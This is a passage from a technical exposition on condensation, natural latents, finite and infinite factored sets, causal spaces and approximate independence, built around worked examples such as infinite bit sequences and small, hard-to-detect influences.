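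Wentworth and Lorell don't connect their work to factored sets, but the definitions imply a connection. A variable that satisfies redundancy is coarser than each observed variable, so its history is contained in the history of each one. The topic is therefore before every word. This matches Garrabrant's requirement that a coarse description come no later than the details.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on factored spaces, developed a related theory called condensation, in which many hidden variables can each apply to some of the observations. Kirchner uses the word "scope" for the observations that a variable applies to. The variables that apply to an observation must together determine it. To answer a question about some of the observations, a reader has to look up every variable whose scope includes at least one of them. The score for that question is the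 number of bits the reader looks up.

Kirchner compares three ways of storing the four bits in the example. The table gives the score for a question about the first two words, which together contain three bits.

| How the information is stored | Bits read | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| each word separately | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| topic once for all three words, plus one bit for each word | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
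| topic once for words 2 and 3, but word 1 separately | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |

A condensation is perfect if no question requires reading more than the minimum. Storing the topic once for all three words achieves this. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation keeps the information in separate pieces, so a reader can answer typical questions from small parts of it.

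*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes Eisenstat's main theorems. A condensation is perfect exactly when any single observation in a concept's scope determines the concept, and the concepts fit a causal graph whose arrows run from wider scopes to the narrower scopes they contain. The score used in the paper counts only what a concept adds to the concepts with wider scopes.

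A concept and all the concepts of wider scope together carry the same information in any two perfect condensations of the same observations, though the concept alone may not. In the example, one person might use the extra bit for the first word to separate "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw", while another might use it to separate "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". The two bits differ, but either one identifies the word once the topic is known.

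Garrabrant's treatment of "blue" and "bleen" can sometimes settle such a choice. Suppose animals come up 70% of the time, and "cat" and "hammer" are each chosen 80% of the time when their topic comes up. The bit that separates "cat" and "hammer" from the rest is then independent of the topic and the alternative bit isn't, which makes the first a better candidate for a factor. Both bits have the same condensation score, because they add the same amount of information to the topic.

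If the topic and the bits for the three words are independent, they can serve as the factors of a factored set. The history of the first word is then {topic, first bit}, the same set of concepts a reader looks up for that word. A concept's scope is the set of words whose histories contain it.

Condensation also covers cases that natural latents can't. Suppose two sentences of two words each are both in English or both in French. Each sentence has its own topic, and every word reveals its language and topic. The language alone doesn't explain why the words within a sentence share a topic, so a natural latent for all four words would have to include the topic of the first sentence, but the words of the second sentence don't reveal it. A condensation can store the language once for all four words and each topic once for its own sentence. Gillen and Chiang prove that any natural latent gives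 a simple condensation, and that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of the agreement between condensations.

They illustrate such a hierarchy with 36 points in a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. The scores are good but not perfect, because a single point doesn't reveal the exact center of its cluster. In cases like this, information about one concept can leak into nearby ones. Eisenstat's more general theorem then shows only that a suitably larger set of concepts in one condensation nearly determines a concept in the other.

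*Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) gives an example of this looser agreement. A point repeatedly moves one step up or down at random, and one person might summarize its path by its position at the halfway mark, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Someone who divides the path at slightly different times gets different concepts, but a few of these new concepts together nearly determine each original one. The post also describes an obstacle in images, where the position of a tree and the shape of one of its branches are separate concepts. If they aren't very different in size, the methods for showing that two condensations agree may not separate them. The post calls for less artificial examples to show where the theory applies.

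The score comes with no method for finding good concepts. Kirchner tested it on features extracted from small language models. Sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal state by a few active features out of many, got 86% of the way to the best possible score on artificial data with seven planted concepts. They also scored higher than principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the openings of children's stories. PCA scored higher when the shared concept was the text's first word, one of 50, because the autoencoder used separate features for individual words. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each token (a word or part of one) separately. Kirchner hasn't tested the central claim that two good representations agree on their concepts.

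### What each framework takes as given

| Framework | Taken as given | What it determines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cartesian frame | an agent's options, the environment's states and the resulting worlds | what the agent controls and observes |
| causal graph with mechanism variables | a list of variables and the results of interventions | which variables are decisions and which are goals |
| causal abstraction | two causal models, a map between them and the allowed interventions | whether the models agree about interventions |
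| natural latents | observed variables and their probabilities | which hidden variable is sure to translate |
| condensation | observed variables and their probabilities | which hidden variables to use, and for which observations |
| factored set model inferred from data | a set of outcomes and the independences among their partitions | which variables come before which |

The experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe are hard for an agent inside the world to carry out. To find an arrow between two variables, an experimenter holds every other variable fixed, including the other mechanisms. An embedded agent that appears in its own graph would have to hold its decision rule fixed while deciding what to try next.

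Natural latents and condensation need only probabilities, but probabilities don't show what an intervention would do. For example, a coin might pick a text's topic before the writer chooses any words, or the writer might choose the first word freely and then stay on its topic. The probabilities are the same either way, but changing the first word from "cat" to "hammer" before the writer continues would affect the later words only in the second case. A factored set inferred from the same data has this limitation too.

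Someone also has to decide what counts as one observation. In the example with two sentences, the four words have no natural latent, but if each sentence counts as a single observation, the language is a natural latent. Kirchner suspects that a similar choice explains the result on web text, where the observations were positions in a random passage rather than units such as phrases.

Garrabrant's inference method avoids this decision by treating every partition of the outcomes as a variable. But it requires knowing which of those variables are exactly independent, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorems still give useful bounds when their conditions hold only approximately.

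## Does the theory hold for infinite worlds and approximate independence?

Garrabrant's proof that structural independence matches statistical independence covers only finite sets of worlds. But many physical quantities can take infinitely many values, and most physical theories have no smallest time step. The theorem also concerns exact independence, which finite data can't establish. In 2021, Garrabrant suspected that the theory of infinite factored sets was interesting and important, but he left it out of his paper's main results because many of the definitions could be extended to infinite sets in more than one way.

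### A question that no single bit affects

Suppose the worlds are all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each bit. Let T be the answer to "does the sequence contain only finitely many 1s?"

The first hundred bits don't matter to T, because they add at most a hundred 1s. The bits from the 101st onward therefore generate T, and so do the bits from the millionth onward. In general, a set of bits generates T exactly when it leaves out only finitely many bits. (If it left out infinitely many, they could all be 0 or all be 1, which could change the answer.)

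The history of T should be the intersection of all these sets. But every bit is missing from at least one of them, so the intersection is empty, and the empty set doesn't generate T because T isn't constant. The proof for finite factored sets shows that the intersection of two generating sets is a generating set. Repeating that step extends the result to any finite number of sets, but removing every bit takes infinitely many steps.

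If a modeler calls the overlap the history of T anyway, T is structurally independent of itself, which in a finite factored set is true only of constants. T also comes strictly before the first bit, even though the first bit has no effect on T and all the later bits together determine it.

Probability theory partly supports this odd result. Kolmogorov's zero-one law states that if the bits are independent, any event that changing finitely many bits cannot affect has probability 0 or 1. For example, if the nth bit is 1 with probability 1/n², the expected number of 1s is about 1.64, so the sequence has finitely many 1s with probability 1. If the probability is 1/n instead, the expected number is infinite, and the sequence has infinitely many 1s with probability 1. In both cases, whether the sequence has finitely many 1s is certain, and a variable whose value is certain is statistically independent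 of itself.

Garrabrant told AXRP that this agreement was a coincidence, then took that back, but he still disliked the definition. In his paper, he acknowledged that the behavior might be a feature.

### All zeros or all ones

A second example could undermine the theorem itself. Let X indicate whether every bit is 0, and Y whether every bit is 1. Flipping any bit of the all-0 sequence changes X, and flipping any bit of the all-1 sequence changes Y. Both variables depend on every factor, so they shouldn't count as structurally independent.

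They are nevertheless statistically independent in every distribution that fits the factored set. If a bit is 1 with probability p, then p(1 − p) is at most ¼. So the probability that the first n bits are all 0, multiplied by the probability that they are all 1, is at most 1/4ⁿ. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so at least one of the two infinite sequences has probability zero. For example, if the probabilities of the bits being 1 are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the all-0 sequence has probability ½ and the all-1 sequence has probability zero, so Y is certain to be false whether or not we learn X.

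The theorem still holds with finitely many bits, but the dependence quickly becomes tiny as the number of bits grows. For example, twenty fair bits can't be all 0 and all 1 at once, but if those two events were independent, they would occur together about once in a trillion trials.

Filan asked whether it would help to allow only measurable variables, meaning those whose values a distribution can assign probabilities to. Garrabrant said that it wouldn't, but that some stricter limit on the variables might.

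### Three definitions of independence

Garrabrant proposed three ways to extend structural independence to infinitely many factors:

- **Disjoint generating sets.** Two variables are independent if one set of factors generates the first and a set with no factors in common generates the second. X is before Y if everything independent of Y is independent of X.
- **Overlap.** The history is the overlap of all generating sets, even when the overlap doesn't generate the variable.
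- **Finite grouping.** A modeler merges the factors into finitely many groups and treats each group as one factor. Two variables are independent if some grouping gives them disjoint histories.

| Variables | Disjoint sets | Overlap | Finite grouping | Statistically independent in every fitting distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T and the first bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| T and T | no | yes | no | yes |
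| T and X | no | yes | no | yes |
| X and Y | no | no | no | yes |

None of the three definitions makes the theorem hold for X and Y. The overlap definition agrees with the probabilities most often, but Garrabrant prefers finite grouping. He conjectures that it is the only one of the three that satisfies the compositional semigraphoid axioms, which are rules for deriving some conditional independences from others.

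By one of these rules, a variable that is independent of the pair (Y, W) must be independent of Y once W is known. The overlap definition violates this rule. T has an empty history, so it is independent of the pair made up of the first bit and whether all the bits match. But once it is known that all the bits match, the first bit determines T, because the sequence has finitely many 1s if that bit is 0 and infinitely many if it is 1.

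The first definition breaks a different rule. Add a factor N that picks a position in the sequence, and let W be the bit at that position. T is independent of N. Once N is fixed, W depends on a single bit and the other bits generate T, so T is also independent of W given N. The rule then implies that T is independent of N and W together. But N and W together depend on every bit, which leaves none to generate T.

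Finite grouping avoids this contradiction because the same groups must be used for every value of N. At least one group contains infinitely many bits, and T depends on it. If N picks a bit from that group, W depends on the group too, so T and W are never independent given N under this definition.

Finite grouping also rejects some independences that seem ordinary. Suppose N picks two different positions instead of one. The two chosen bits are independent given N in every distribution that fits. But any finite grouping puts some pair of bits in the same group, and N might pick that pair, so finite grouping doesn't count the chosen bits as independent given N.

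*Countably Factored Spaces* instead develops a definition close to the overlap definition, for a countable infinity of factors. It allows only "sufficiently nice" variables, which excludes Garrabrant's counterexample, and the semigraphoid axioms hold with this restriction. It proves that structural independence implies statistical independence, but does not prove the converse.

### Finitely many factors with infinitely many values

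These difficulties come from having infinitely many factors. With finitely many, every variable has a history, even when a factor can take any real value, because taking overlaps ends after finitely many steps. Garrabrant's proof of the main theorem doesn't carry over directly to this case, but he conjectured in 2021 that the theorem still holds.

Matthias G. Mayer, who wrote the 2024 paper on factored spaces with Garrabrant and others, posted *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* in November 2023. His more general theory, *A Theory of Structural Independence*, lets a variable's history differ from world to world. In the small thermometer, for example, the history of the two coins given their mean is empty unless the mean is ½. Mayer's theorem starts with a family of independent variables, which serve as factors. The histories of X and Y given Z are disjoint with probability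 1 exactly when the family's independence implies that X and Y are independent given Z.

The theorem includes the condition "with probability 1" because a continuous variable usually takes each exact value with probability zero, so what happens at one value of Z shouldn't matter. The drawback is that the history now depends partly on a probability distribution. For example, two independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are equal with probability zero, so the question "are they equal?" counts as a constant with an empty history, even though its answer depends on both numbers. The same convention removes the conflict between X and Y, since the answer to at least one of them is certain under any given distribution.

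Mayer gives an example of data for which a modeler might want continuous variables. If the points on a graph of two real-valued measurements all lie almost exactly on the diagonal, the modeler may want to infer another variable, because two independent continuous factors would hardly ever produce such a graph.

### Continuous time

Garrabrant wants infinitely many factors mainly because they might describe continuous time. Pearl's methods rely on direct causes, which are hard to find in continuous time because there is always another moment between any two. "Before" in a factored set resembles "ancestor" rather than "parent", so it doesn't need direct causes. A modeler can also describe an interval in ever finer detail, because every partition counts as a variable. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in *Causal Universes* that physics looks like a continuous version of a causal graph, and Garrabrant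 hopes infinite factored sets could offer a new way to look at physics.

Suppose random collisions push a particle along a line for an hour, and the total push in each minute is an independent factor. The history of the particle's position after 20 minutes contains 20 factors, and the history of its position after 30 minutes contains those 20 and ten more. If each second has its own factor instead, the histories contain 1,200 and 1,800 factors, and the two positions keep the same order. There is no shortest interval, so a modeler who keeps dividing never reaches a final list of factors. Finite grouping suits this example well because it works by merging factors, such as sixty one-second factors into a one-minute factor.

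Quantities spread out over space are harder. If the starting temperature at each point of a metal rod is a factor, the temperatures must combine freely, so the worlds include rods whose temperature jumps at every point. Physicists normally assume that temperature varies smoothly, but then the temperatures at nearby points constrain each other and can't be separate factors. A modeler could instead use as factors the heights of the waves that add up to the temperature profile. But each wave runs along the whole rod, so the temperature at a typical point depends on almost all of them, and histories no longer resemble light cones.

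### Causal spaces

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park et al., 2023) also starts from a product. Its "causal space" consists of a list of coordinates, a probability distribution over the combinations of their values, and a "causal kernel" for each subset of the coordinates. The kernel gives the distribution that results from setting those coordinates to chosen values. Those coordinates keep their chosen values, and setting no coordinates leaves the original distribution unchanged.

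Unlike factors, coordinates don't have to be independent, so both bits from the earlier two-bit data can be coordinates. The kernel for the first bit records whether that bit influences the second. If the first bit does influence the second, setting the first to 1 gives the second an 80% chance of being 1. If only a hidden common cause connects them, the chance stays at its overall level of 38%.

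Causal spaces can also represent some changes that factored sets can't, such as forcing the thermometer to read 2 when the mean is 0. If the mean and the reading are both coordinates, the space includes that combination even though it has probability zero, and a kernel can describe what happens when someone forces it.

However, the modeler has to supply the kernels. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) explains that causal spaces take the kernels as primitive, whereas structural causal models encode causes in equations. The framework allows uncountably many coordinates, so it can already include one for every instant of continuous time. But the modeler then labels the coordinates with times at the start, while Garrabrant wants to derive the time order.

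The original theory also covered only single causal spaces, without maps from a detailed space to a coarse one. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines such maps. It also defines products of causal spaces, whose components are causally independent of one another. A factor is more like one of these components than like a coordinate.

### Influences too small to notice

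Even in a finite factored set, a factor either belongs to a variable's history or doesn't, however small its effect. Suppose fair coins A and B set the bits X and Y. A third factor, G, has a million equally likely values. For one of them, Y copies A instead of B. Then

H(X) = {A} and H(Y) = {A, B, G},

so X is strictly before Y. If Y instead copied A for all but one of G's values, the histories would be exactly the same. Without the copying, H(Y) would be {B}, and neither variable would be before the other.

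In the first case, X and Y match with probability 0.5000005. The excess over one half would reach two standard errors only after about four trillion observations. With any realistic amount of data, the two bits look independent. A database that records them as independent rules out the true model. Causal graphs have the same weakness, because an arrow is either present or absent.

Garrabrant told AXRP that his inference method makes most sense for a trial that someone can repeat "an obnoxious number of times". Filan had asked how he could find the factors of his own life, which he can't rerun. Garrabrant sees the uses for embedded agents as separate from this kind of inference. An agent could assume a factored set and reason with it.

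Whether an agent can safely ignore a one-in-a-million influence depends on what is at stake. If the rare case costs $100, ignoring it costs a hundredth of a cent on average, but if the rare case costs $1 billion, the average is $1,000. Structural independence can't express this difference, because it doesn't use probabilities or values.

Dropping factors with little influence on a variable from its history can fail when many small influences add up. Suppose we measure a factor's influence by the probability that redrawing it changes the variable, and drop factors below some threshold. In the example, redrawing A changes Y with probability one in two million, so A would drop out of Y's history. But now consider the majority result of 1,000,001 fair coin flips. Redrawing any one coin changes the result with probability of only about 0.0004, so a threshold of 0.001 would leave the result with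 an empty history, although the coins completely determine it. This is a finite version of the problem with T, which all the bits determine together but no single bit affects.

Small dependences also accumulate between variables. By the composition axiom, a variable that is independent of each of several others is independent of all of them together. Suppose a fair bit has a million noisy copies, each matching it independently with probability 50.1%. Any one copy is almost useless for guessing the bit, but the majority is right about 98% of the time. A version of the theory for approximate independence would therefore have to track how errors grow as it combines variables. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems do this for natural latents, but there is no comparable result yet for factored sets.
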